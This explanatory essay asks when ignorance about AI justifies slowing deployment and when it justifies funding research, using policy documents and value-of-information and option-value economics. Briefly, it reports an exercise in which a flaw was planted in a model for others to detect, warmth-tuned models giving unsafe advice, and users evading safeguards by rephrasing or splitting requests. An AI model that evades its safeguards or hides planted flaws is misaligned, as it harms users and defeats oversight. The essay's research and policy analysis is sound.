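# When ignorance about a technology is a reason to slow its deployment, and when it is a reason to fund research

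## What does agreeing that a technology is poorly understood settle?

New technologies usually reach the public before anyone knows all of their effects, so companies and governments have to decide how fast to deploy them while partly ignorant of the dangers. They can fund research into those dangers, delay the technology until someone has done the research, do both, or do neither. In the current case of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), developers, officials and critics of the industry describe what they do not know in nearly the same words but give different advice.

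In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, conceded that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He mainly proposed more research into the inner workings of models, a field known as interpretability, along with light disclosure rules and export controls on chips. Three months later, the Trump administration similarly conceded in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the inner workings of frontier systems (the most capable ones) "are poorly understood" (reprinted in Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint*, 2025). It proposed investing in interpretability, and the same list of measures included removing regulation and speeding up the adoption of AI in government and the military.

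By the end of that year, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They too regard the machinery inside a modern model as "effectively opaque to human observers". They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI, and the halt could last for decades.

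*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest admission that AI is poorly understood, and by design it makes no policy recommendations. It drew on more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Governments asked for the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.

The phrase "poorly understood" covers several separate problems. Developers train an AI model towards a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word, which captures only part of what they want from it. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, because the model spreads information across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do once people are using it. Anthropic's researchers had found over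 30 million internal concepts in one mid-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more, and on that guess they had mapped 3% at best.

Some of the ignorance comes from secrecy rather than unanswered scientific questions. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. A government could fix that with a disclosure rule, without funding research or delaying releases.

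### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evidence dilemma* for the problem policymakers face because capabilities change quickly while evidence about risks comes slowly. If policymakers act early on limited evidence, they may entrench a measure that does not work or does harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed in the meantime.

People can read the dilemma as an argument for caution or for patience because "waiting" has no fixed meaning. In the dilemma, it means waiting to regulate while companies go on releasing products. Where a product needs approval before sale, as new medicines generally do, waiting for evidence keeps the product off the market. The effect of waiting therefore depends on what the rules allow in the meantime.

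### Terms

*Deployment* means putting a technology into use outside the laboratory, as a company does when it opens a chatbot to the public. *Development* means building a more capable version, as the same company does when it trains a larger successor without releasing it. Proposals to "slow AI" often concern only one of these. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would stop development but let people keep using present systems. Stopping development eventually limits deployment too, because a company can't release a model that hasn't been trained, but a company can stop releasing models and keep building them.

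A step is *reversible* if those who took it can undo it later without unbearable loss, as when a company switches off a model that runs on its own servers. It is *irreversible* if they cannot undo it, or if undoing it would mean a loss that nobody would accept. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible because the company cannot recall the copies. Harms need to be labelled separately, because a reversible step can cause irreversible harm, as when a manufacturer withdraws a drug that has already killed patients.

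The *cost of delay* is the benefits lost, and the harms left unprevented, while people hold a technology back. If an AI system would catch tumours that doctors miss, each month of delay leaves some of those tumours undetected. In the debate over AI, people often describe the loss as strategic. At the front of the White House plan, President Trump describes competitors racing to exploit the technology and treats American dominance as a matter of national security, so in his view a year of delay would reduce America's lead.

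*Learning before use* means getting information about dangers from laboratory work or the passing of time. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team deliberately planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, and the exercise did not require any customer to use the model. *Learning from use* means getting information that appears only on deployment. In a medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

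It can be hard to tell whether a danger can be found by testing before release or only in deployment. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of language models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, after being fine-tuned to sound warm. These models still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable ones. Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only in deployment. But researchers found these errors in a study, so a better test might have found them before release too.

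### From ignorance to advice

Recommending what to do about a poorly understood technology also requires judgments about how likely the various harms are, how bad they would be, what would be lost by delaying, and how people will come to understand the technology. People who agree that a technology is poorly understood can disagree on any of these. Amodei and the treaty's drafters do disagree, though not quite where one would expect.

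Whether someone supports the treaty depends surprisingly little on how probable they think disaster is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They also quote Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. These are different events, since a civilisation can survive a catastrophe, and the drafters may well put the danger higher than 10%. Still, someone who held exactly Amodei's estimate could sign the treaty.

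They differ much more about whether research will end the ignorance. In 2025 Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Scher and colleagues think alignment research would not succeed in a race against AI development, because the field is too young and aligning advanced AI with human values is too hard.

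Amodei's dates alone would seem to favour delay. He expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before the end of the period in which he expected researchers to learn to understand it, and he was very concerned about deploying such systems without better interpretability. He supported some delay, arguing that if export controls gave democracies a lead of a year or two over China, they could use part of it to do the research. He went no further because he believed that the technology's progress is "driven by forces too powerful to stop". Scher and colleagues reject that claim, at least for a world in which governments have come to share their fears. They accept that stopping would mean forgone benefits, costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some new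 opportunities for authoritarian power.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a burden of proof for safety claims that becomes stricter as the possible failures become more severe and less reversible. That seems sensible, but it explicitly bases caution on the stakes, not on ignorance alone. Navaie also grants that no finite set of tests can give full assurance about a general-purpose system, because the range of possible inputs has no practical limit. A rule of "no deployment until we understand it" is therefore a permanent ban unless it specifies how much understanding is enough.

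Publishing more papers does not necessarily reduce ignorance. In a pilot count of ten papers on alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Still, a funder who expects research to settle whether a system is safe should ask who will check the results.

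### Two levers

The choice involves two levers, research effort and the pace of deployment, and a government can move either one without the other.

The White House plan takes the *fund and continue* position. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed its proposal for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness at DARPA, the American defence research agency. A government that takes this position may even fund research to speed up deployment, on the argument that ignorance is holding adoption back. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* starts from a national commission's warning that AI systems perceived as unreliable will "stall out", because leaders will not adopt them and operators will mistrust them.

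*Fund and slow* combines a research programme with a delay, so that the results can arrive before the technology spreads further. Its supporters must believe that research during the delay will produce answers worth more than the benefits lost by waiting.

It can make sense to *slow deployment without funding research*. A small country might let its larger neighbours deploy first and watch what happens to them, forgoing some benefits but spending almost nothing on research. Others may think that some research is itself part of the danger. Scher and colleagues would prohibit work on algorithms that advance AI towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) while they wait for progress on alignment. Advice to fund "more research" therefore needs to specify which kind, since a government may well want more of one kind and less of another.

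Societies neither slow the deployment of most new products nor fund research into them. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is minor and easy to fix, or when no finding would change what anybody does, because the research would then have no value for the decision.

A call for more research is also a call for more caution only when the research has to be finished before deployment continues. That requires both that the answers would come too late at the present pace and that deploying without them would cause a loss that later answers could not reverse. If engineers can find a flaw after deployment and repair it everywhere within months, funding their work is enough. If the flaw shows only when millions of people use the system, a full stop would also prevent researchers from learning about it, so delay would need a justification other than giving them time to find it.

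There are also options between deploying a technology as usual and halting it. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers could not rule out, from tests before release, that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers released the models with additional safeguards, without waiting until they could answer the question. How good that decision was depends on how well the safeguards work, and users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

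### The 2023 pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, is the best-known argument for delaying AI because it is poorly understood. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It argued that developers were racing to build systems that no one, "not even their creators", could "understand, predict, or reliably control". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including that of Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations.

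The signatories called for both a pause and public funding for safety research. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. The pause would apply only to development. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explained that systems already on the market could stay there.

The weak point of the proposed pause was its length, since nobody derived the six months from an estimate of how long the missing knowledge would take to acquire. The institute wrote that the governance work it proposed would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also reassured critics that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Both statements are plausible, but a pause that short would also limit what anyone could learn during it. The institute's better defence was that a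 pause would let competing companies coordinate and would build political will. That may be right, but it is an argument about competition, and it would apply even to a technology that everybody fully understood.

The pause the letter called for did not happen. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a secondary summary, companies kept accelerating and invested vast sums in infrastructure, while governments took up AI governance with new urgency. (Some developers did halt parts of their training in 2026, after incidents with their own systems.) Bengio and colleagues provide firmer evidence about the companies, estimating that the cost of developing leading models has grown roughly 3.5 times a year since 2020. Governments met at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which led to the series of reports that Bengio chairs. The summit came after the letter, but that does not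 prove the letter caused it. Governments used the summit to start a programme for gathering evidence, and training runs continued alongside it.

The institute tried again in late 2025 with a statement against superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement asked for a prohibition with no fixed length, to be lifted only when most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. This fixes the fault in the earlier letter by making the delay last until the technology is better understood. But because nobody knows how long that will take, nobody can say in advance how much would be lost by waiting.

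## When is it worth learning more before deciding?

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on how much learning more would improve the decision. Decision theorists call this improvement the *value of information*. They calculate it as the expected result of choosing after learning some fact, minus the expected result of choosing now.

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gives formulas for people who can run a test before committing themselves, such as a manufacturer deciding whether to accept a batch of parts. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) applies the same idea to a construction company about to submit a sealed bid. If a clairvoyant offered to reveal the lowest competing bid, the company should pay at most the profit it could expect with that knowledge minus the profit it could expect without it. The knowledge is valuable only because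 the company would use it to change its plans, either by bidding just below its rival or by not bidding.

### A base case

Suppose that a new technology is worth +10 if it is safe and −40 if it is harmful, and that the chance of its being harmful is 15%. Keeping it off the market is worth 0. (The numbers are invented, and the unit could be money, lives or anything else that measures both the benefit and the harm.)

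Deploying the technology without learning more has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5. That is better than 0, so someone who must choose now and goes by expected value should deploy.

Now suppose that a perfect study would reveal whether the technology is safe. The same person would deploy it if it were safe and withhold it if it were harmful, and could expect 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 = 8.5. The study is therefore worth 8.5 − 2.5 = 6. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the *expected value of perfect information*, or EVPI:

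EVPI = E[ maxₐ u(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

Here θ is the true state of the world (safe or harmful), a is the action (deploy or withhold), u is what the action is worth in that state, and E is the average over the states, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term the decision maker learns the state before picking the best action, while in the second they have to pick one action for all states.

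The study's value of 6 comes entirely from the 15% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case the study prevents a loss of 40 (15% of 40 is 6). If the technology is safe, the study only confirms the plan to deploy and adds no value. So a study can be well worth funding even though it will probably find nothing wrong.

Real tests miss things. Suppose that a test detects half of harmful technologies and never raises a false alarm. It will give a warning 7.5% of the time, and the decision maker will then withhold the technology. Otherwise the result is clear, the chance of harm falls from 15% to about 8%, and the decision maker deploys. The expected result is 0.85 × 10 − 0.075 × 40 = 5.5, which makes the test worth 3. Raiffa and Schlaifer's name for this is the *expected value of sample information*, or EVSI:

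EVSI = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) | z ] ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

Here z is the result of the test. For each possible result, the decision maker picks the best action using the updated probabilities, then averages over all the possible results.

False alarms lower the value of a test. If this test also wrongly flagged a tenth of safe technologies as dangerous, it would be worth 2.15. If it flagged more than about 35% of them, a sensible decision maker would ignore its warnings, and it would be worth nothing. Its value before subtracting its price can't be negative, because a decision maker can always ignore the result.

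### Why greater ignorance can make research less valuable

A person knows least about a yes-or-no question when both answers seem equally likely, but in the base case that isn't when research is worth most. The table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −40 and varies the chance of harm.

| Chance of harm | Better choice without research | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the test that detects half |
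|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | deploy | 2 | 1 |
| 15% | deploy | 6 | 3 |
| 20% | either | 8 | 4 |
| 30% | withhold | 7 | 1 |
| 40% | withhold | 6 | 0 |
| 50% | withhold | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | withhold | 1 | 0 |

Perfect knowledge is worth most when the chance of harm is 20%, where deploying and withholding are equally good. Raiffa and Schlaifer call such a point the *breakeven value*. Near it, neither action is much better than the other, so news in either direction would settle the choice. At 50%, perfect knowledge is worth less than it was at 15%, and the imperfect test is worth nothing. The technology would be withheld whatever the test showed, because even after a clear result the chance of harm would be one in three, which is too high to deploy.

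The value of learning more depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. If the bad version of the technology were disappointing, worth +2 instead of −40, people would deploy it either way. Even if they were completely unsure which version they had, finding out wouldn't help them decide.

The value of research also depends on the decision maker's other options. Suppose a developer can add safeguards that reduce the benefit of a safe technology from 10 to 7 but limit the harm of a dangerous one to −5. At a 15% chance of harm, deploying with safeguards is worth 5.2, and perfect knowledge would add only 3.3. The test that detects half of harmful technologies would add about 0.4. Good safeguards can therefore partly replace research, and a developer who trusts its safeguards has less reason to wait.

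Perfect knowledge is worth 6 in both the 15% row and the 40% row, so two people who hold those estimates could agree on the research budget. But the one who puts the danger at 15% would deploy during the research and use the results to decide whether to stop, while the one who puts it at 40% would keep the technology off the market and use the results to decide whether to start. They would also disagree about the imperfect test, which is worth 3 to one of them and nothing to the other. So a high value of information does not by itself show whether to deploy the technology while the research is under way.

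A study also can't supply the probabilities needed to decide whether to run it. Raiffa and Schlaifer say that when people can take only one sample, or when each round of sampling is expensive to set up, the choice of whether to sample must depend critically on the decision maker's prior probabilities. They say the decision maker has an unavoidable responsibility to state those probabilities as accurately as possible, even if he or she wishes they rested on more evidence. This is a difficulty for people who call for AI research on the ground that nobody can estimate the risks, because anyone who sets a research budget is already relying on a rough estimate of what the research might reveal.

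### Price and delay

A study also has to be worth what it costs. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the expected cost of a study from its expected value and call the remainder the *expected net gain of sampling*. Both must be measured in the same unit, which need not be money. In one of their examples, a clinic director deciding whether to replace an old drug with a new one measures the outcome by the number of patients cured. The main cost of further experiments is then their effect on how many participants are cured. If the new drug has unpleasant side effects, the director can decide how much higher its cure rate would have to be to make up for them, and adjust the figures accordingly.

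The value of perfect information is the most anyone should spend on learning more before deciding. In the base case this is 6, so a study isn't worth doing if its price plus the loss from waiting for it exceeds 6, however well designed it is. A funder can therefore reject some proposals without predicting what they would find.

The benefits lost while waiting for a study can easily outweigh its value. Suppose that research costs 0.5 and that each month of waiting loses 0.25 in benefits. It would be worth waiting up to 22 months for perfect knowledge, but only 10 months for the test that detects half of harmful technologies. If that test took a year, its net gain would be −0.5, and the person in the base case should not hold up deployment for it. The test would still be worth far more than the 0.5 it costs if its results could be used after deployment. That depends on whether the deployment,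 and the harm it had done by then, could be undone.

Delay is a loss only for someone who would otherwise deploy the technology. A person who puts the chance of harm at 30% would withhold it anyway, so they lose nothing more by waiting for a study, and a good enough result would let them release it. The same research programme can therefore lead one person to deploy later and another to deploy sooner.

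### Ignorance of mechanism and ignorance of outcomes

People who call a technology poorly understood may mean that nobody knows how it works or that nobody knows what it will do. The base case is about ignorance of what it will do. In these formulas, knowing how the technology works has value only if it changes someone's estimate of the outcomes enough to change the decision.

General anaesthesia shows that people can know a treatment works long before they know why. On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave a patient ether at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston while a surgeon removed a tumour from his neck, and the patient felt no pain. Ether then dominated anaesthesia for a century, according to *Touch, light, wounding*, a review of how anaesthetics affect plants. Nobody could explain why it worked. *From molecule to oblivion* recounts that scientists long presumed anaesthetics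 act on the fats in cell membranes, until a 1978 paper convinced them that the targets are proteins. *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors* found that after more than 160 years of routine use there was still no consensus on what defines the anaesthetised state.

Surgeons did not need to know how anaesthesia worked, because they could see the main outcomes. Patients lost consciousness, felt nothing during the operation and usually woke up afterwards. Waiting for scientists to find the mechanism would have meant more than a century of surgery without anaesthesia. The decision would also have relied heavily on the membrane theory, which turned out to be mistaken.

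Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is a similar case. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, mention it along with anaesthesia in answering the objection that insisting on human understanding would lead to deaths. They think doctors may use a treatment that has worked in clinical trials even if no one can fully explain it yet. They propose that scientists label the finding as verified but not yet understood, and that follow-up research give priority to findings whose failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. This policy funds research while deployment continues. It fits the arithmetic above because once trials have shown that a treatment is safe and effective, an explanation is unlikely to change the decision to use it.

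Heidari and Mohseni also consider understanding valuable in its own right. This may well justify paying for research, but it is a weak reason to delay a technology, because an explanation that arrives ten years after deployment is just as satisfying. Their more practical argument is that people who understand a system can anticipate, diagnose and correct its failures, and a society that relies on things nobody understands loses some of that ability. An explanation is useful in situations that trials did not cover.

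Anaesthesia had such gaps. More than a century and a half of use had settled the outcomes that appear within hours, such as whether a patient wakes up. Slower effects, such as subtle changes to a child's developing brain, were much harder to see, and some remained in dispute. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, a later review, describes many conflicting studies on whether anaesthetics damage or protect the nervous system, and calls knowledge of the molecular mechanisms critical to making sense of them. It is still unclear which molecular targets matter most.

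### Which kind of ignorance is it with AI?

Amodei and the White House have conceded that people do not understand the inner workings of AI models. People are also ignorant of outcomes, because the pre-release tests that Bengio and colleagues describe are unreliable. If the inner workings were the only unknown, the history of anaesthesia would be a good reason to fund interpretability research and carry on deploying.

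Not knowing how a technology works and not knowing what it will do are arguably more closely linked for AI than for medicines. An anaesthetist uses a drug for a single purpose, on bodies much like those of earlier patients, so past operations are good evidence about the next one. People use a general-purpose AI model for tasks that nobody listed in advance, and testers can try only the situations they thought of. On this view, developers need some idea of how the model arrives at its answers to predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested.

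Work by Navaie and by Heidari and Mohseni supports this argument. Navaie points out that no finite set of tests can give full assurance about a general-purpose system. Heidari and Mohseni warn that an AI system that is more accurate than human researchers may not stay accurate in new domains. They add that checks on its reliability should not rest wholly on the system itself and, for now, need people who understand the subject.

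In the base case, the test misses half of harmful technologies. If it misses them purely by chance, a second run would catch half of the remainder and be worth 1.5. But if it misses them because they do harm only in situations the testers never thought of, a second run would miss the same ones, and neither it nor any further run would be worth anything. Research into the mechanism would be worth another 3, as much as the original test, if it exposed all the remaining cases. If the argument is right, more testing of the same kind is a poor substitute for interpretability research, and a long list of passed tests is weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests.

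The argument has weaknesses. Testers can think of more situations, as the researchers who studied the warm-sounding models did, and they can collect new ones from early users. Research into mechanisms can also miss a danger, which could easily lie among the many concepts in a model that nobody has yet identified. And scientists can hold a plausible explanation for decades before finding out that it is wrong, as they did with the membrane theory of anaesthesia.

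How far test results can be trusted without an explanation of how a system works depends mostly on how varied its uses are. A model that only looks for tumours in one type of scan can be tested much like a drug. Its developers can try it on thousands of scans from the hospitals that will use it, and if it performs well, doctors have little need to know how it recognises a tumour. The developers would have to test it again if a hospital bought a different scanner. A general assistant that writes software, gives medical advice and operates other programs faces situations every day that differ from those it was tested in, so not knowing how it works is a much better reason to doubt its test results.

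## Why does a decision that cannot be undone favour waiting?

In the base case the decision maker chose only once, but people make deployment decisions repeatedly, and what they can do next year depends on what they do this year. A company that holds a product back can still release it later, but it can't always withdraw a product it has released. Two papers from 1974 showed that when a decision can't be undone, waiting is worth more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits suggests.

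Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on a tract of wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, a planner who ignores the prospect of learning more and replaces everything unknown with an average takes the irreversible step too often. This is true even of planners who don't mind risk and care only about average results.

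Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, gave a short proof. There are two periods, and a planner who builds in the first cannot restore the land in the second. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in each period, 1 stands for land that is built on and 0 for land that is preserved, and θ is whatever nobody yet knows about the second period. The planner's choices are worth:

Build now: B₁(1) + E[ B₂(1, θ) ]

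Preserve now, ignoring what there is to learn: B₁(0) + max{ E[ B₂(0, θ) ], E[ B₂(1, θ) ] }

Preserve now, expecting to learn θ: B₁(0) + E[ max{ B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) } ]

Building has the same value whether or not the planner expects to learn, because the buildings will stay whatever the planner learns. Preserving is worth at least as much to a planner who expects to learn as to one who doesn't, because choosing after seeing θ can't do worse on average than choosing in advance (a case of Jensen's inequality). Expecting to learn can therefore change the planner's choice from building to preserving, but never the reverse.

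Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a partly invented example. In the 1970s a search high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico found a perennial wild relative of maize, which might let breeders create a maize that grows back every year. Building there earlier would have wiped it out. Fisher and Hanemann put the expected future benefits at about $3.1 billion for building and under $0.8 billion for preserving, with only a one-in-four chance that preserving would pay off at all. A planner who used these averages would build if there were any immediate advantage. They calculated that the planner should build only if the immediate advantage was at least $328 million, because research might show that the plant was worth more than the buildings.

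The argument for waiting requires ignorance and an irreversible step, and the OECD adds that there must also be a chance to learn more. If nobody will know more next year, a planner who waits will face the same choice again, having lost a year's benefits.

### The base case over two periods

Suppose people can use the technology from the base case for two periods of equal length. The payoffs in each period and the 15% chance of harm are the same as before, and a perfect study finishes between the periods. Payoffs in the two periods count equally.

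If deployment is irreversible, deploying now is worth 2.5 in each of the two periods, or 5 in total. Waiting is worth nothing in the first period and 8.5 in the second, because people will deploy the technology only if the study shows it isn't harmful. If deployment is reversible, deploying now is worth 2.5 in the first period and 8.5 in the second, because people can withdraw the technology if the study shows it is harmful.

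| Deployment | Deploy now | Wait for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 5 | 8.5 |
| Reversible | 11 | 8.5 |

People should wait if a deployment is irreversible and go ahead if it is reversible, even when they are equally ignorant in both cases and expect the same study at the same time. Once they had made an irreversible deployment, they could not act on the study's results. If they could reverse it, they could use the results just as well after deploying, so waiting would only make them miss a period of benefits.

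The reversible row assumes that withdrawing the technology also ends the harm. If the harm from a withdrawn technology continued at 40 in the second period, deploying now would again be worth 5, and waiting would be better.

Many deployments fall between the two rows. A company can withdraw a product, but only by compensating customers, breaking contracts and finding an alternative for people who rely on it. Deploying now is then worth 11 minus 15% of the cost of withdrawal, so waiting is better once that cost exceeds about 17. That is less than half of the 40 that withdrawal would save, so the case for waiting can hold even for a technology that people could withdraw, and would if they had to.

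### What the option is worth

Economists use the term *quasi-option value* for what someone who has waited gains from learning. In the irreversible case, waiting is worth 8.5 with the study. Without the study it is worth 2.5, because a person who learned nothing would still deploy in the second period. The quasi-option value is the difference, 6.

This equals the value of perfect information in the one-period base case, but Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that option value and the value of information are distinct. Quasi-option value is a *conditional* value of information because it measures what the study is worth if the planner waits. In the overall decision, the study is worth only 3.5, because it raises the value of the best plan from 5 (deploy now) to 8.5 (wait).

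Waiting can therefore be the worse choice even when the option value is positive. If the loss per period were 20 instead of 40, the quasi-option value would still be 3, because the study would help anyone who had waited for it. But deploying now would be worth 11 and waiting 8.5.

Economists have a similar theory for companies. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a model from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment, in which a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year for ever, but cannot recover the money if it changes its mind. The price of widgets will change next year and then stay fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory costs 1,000, that a widget sells for 120 now and for either 180 or 60 from next year, with equal chances, and that the interest rate is 10%. Building now has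 an expected profit of 320. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is about 445 in today's money. A firm that followed the usual rule of investing whenever the expected profit is positive would build now and give up about 125 in expected profit.

Fisher thought that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was equivalent to the quasi-option value. Later economists corrected this, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains the difference. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net gain from being able to wait, which is 3.5 in the irreversible base case, and a planner should wait whenever it is positive. With the quasi-option value, deploying now is the best choice only if its expected value is greater than the quasi-option value plus the value of deploying later without having learned anything. With a loss of 35 per period, deploying now is worth 6.5 and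 the quasi-option value is 5.25, so a planner who compared only those two figures would deploy, even though waiting is worth 8.5.

Impatience weakens the case for waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Waiting to learn the payoff is better than starting now only if the decision maker values next period's results at more than two-thirds of this period's.

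*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this theory to companies adopting AI. A company can deploy it fully, wait, or pay for a limited pilot that builds its skills. If the quality of future models becomes more uncertain but its average stays the same, waiting and piloting become more valuable, while the value of deploying is unchanged. Faster expected progress can also be a reason to delay full deployment, if a system installed today would benefit little from later improvements. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, counts only the company's own gains and losses. A company could therefore have good reason to wait even if AI harmed nobody, but possible harm to outsiders would not make it wait longer.

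### Research speed against severity

So far the study has always finished in time. Suppose that it finishes between the periods only with probability p, that deployment is irreversible, and that a harmful technology causes a loss of L per period instead of 40. One period of blind deployment is then worth

D = 8.5 − 0.15L

and deploying now is worth 2D. Someone who waits gets 8.5 in the second period if the study has finished. If it hasn't, they have to choose blind, and they get D or 0, whichever is greater. When D is positive, waiting is better if

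8.5p + (1 − p)D > 2D, which means p > D / (0.15L)

The top of the fraction is the value of the period of blind deployment given up by waiting. The bottom is the average loss that a finished study prevents in the remaining period. At a loss of 40, the fraction is 2.5 / 6, so waiting is worthwhile only if the study has at least a 42% chance of finishing in time.

| Loss per period if harmful (L) | Value of one period of blind deployment (D) | Chance of a timely answer needed to justify waiting | If the chance is 10% | If it is 50% | If it is 90% |
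|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 | no chance is high enough | deploy | deploy | deploy |
| 30 | 4 | 89% | deploy | deploy | wait |
| 40 | 2.5 | 42% | deploy | wait | wait |
| 50 | 1 | 13% | deploy | wait | wait |
| 60 | −0.5 | none needed | wait | wait | wait |

If the loss is less than about 28, waiting is never worthwhile, even if the answer is certain to arrive. If it is more than about 57, deploying the technology without the answer is never worthwhile, so people should hold it back however slow the research is, and only research can lead to its deployment.

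Between those figures, the speed of research matters, but the severity of the harm matters at least as much. If the loss is 30, waiting is justified only when research has at least an 89% chance of producing an answer. If the loss is 50, a 13% chance is enough. Two people who expect the same from research may therefore give opposite advice if they disagree moderately about how bad the harm would be.

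If deployment were fully reversible, the speed of research would not affect when to deploy. Deploying now would be better at any loss below about 57, because people could act on the research findings whenever they came. This is a reason to ask whether a deployment can be withdrawn before arguing about how long the research will take.

### When better information does not call for more caution

The 1974 result covers all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann found that some of the conclusions need modifying when a planner can choose how much of the land to build on. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that planners learn the same amount whether or not they build. That assumption is false for dangers that appear only when a technology is used.

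*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) restates a more general condition that Larry Epstein published in 1980. Deploying slightly more today changes the best result people can achieve tomorrow, by an amount that depends on how dangerous they will then believe the technology to be. If the graph of that change against their belief is concave (it bends downwards), the prospect of better information is a reason to deploy less today. If the graph is convex (it bends upwards), that prospect is a reason to deploy more. If the graph bends both ways, the effect of that prospect depends on the case.

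The curvature matters because better information spreads out people's possible later estimates of harm without changing the average estimate. A good study moves an estimated 15% chance of harm close to either 0 or 100%. Spreading out the inputs of a concave function in this way lowers its average value.

The base case satisfies Epstein's condition. If people come to believe that the chance of harm is π, a period of use is worth 10 − 50π to them. When π is below 20%, having deployed makes no difference to their payoff, because they would deploy anyway. Above 20%, an irreversible deployment leaves them worse off by 50π − 10, because they cannot stop using a technology they no longer want. Plotted against π, the change in payoff from having deployed is flat and then slopes down, so it is concave. With reversible deployment it is flat throughout, and the prospect of better information has no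 effect on what they should do today.

The condition is much harder to satisfy when harm builds up with exposure, as it does with asbestos or carbon dioxide. In the model of Gollier and colleagues, people consume a possibly toxic good in two periods, and all the damage comes in the second. Research between the periods improves their estimate of that damage. The prospect of better research affects today's consumption in two opposite ways, even if nothing is irreversible. Better-informed people will manage the second period more efficiently, so they expect to be better off and need to economise less now. But they will also react more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future exposure more variable, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now.

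The balance depends on people's preferences. Let v be people's utility from consumption in the second period. Their *absolute risk aversion* is A = −v″/v′, and their *absolute prudence*, which measures how strongly they save against future risks, is P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues prove that better information is a reason for more prevention now only if P is greater than 2A. This condition is sufficient only for certain utility functions or certain kinds of risk, such as a risk with two possible outcomes.

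For the utility function that economists use most often, the condition requires relative risk aversion to be less than 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel out. Several climate models assumed that value, and Gollier and colleagues suspect this is why learning hardly mattered in those models.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for prevention when people are prudent enough. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of fairly informative research reduced the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not clean up the toxic stock faster than it decayed. With relative risk aversion of 2, irreversibility and the other effects worked in opposite directions, and slightly better research could raise or lower consumption. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a working paper from the research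 institute Resources for the Future, gives evidence that the 1974 result holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

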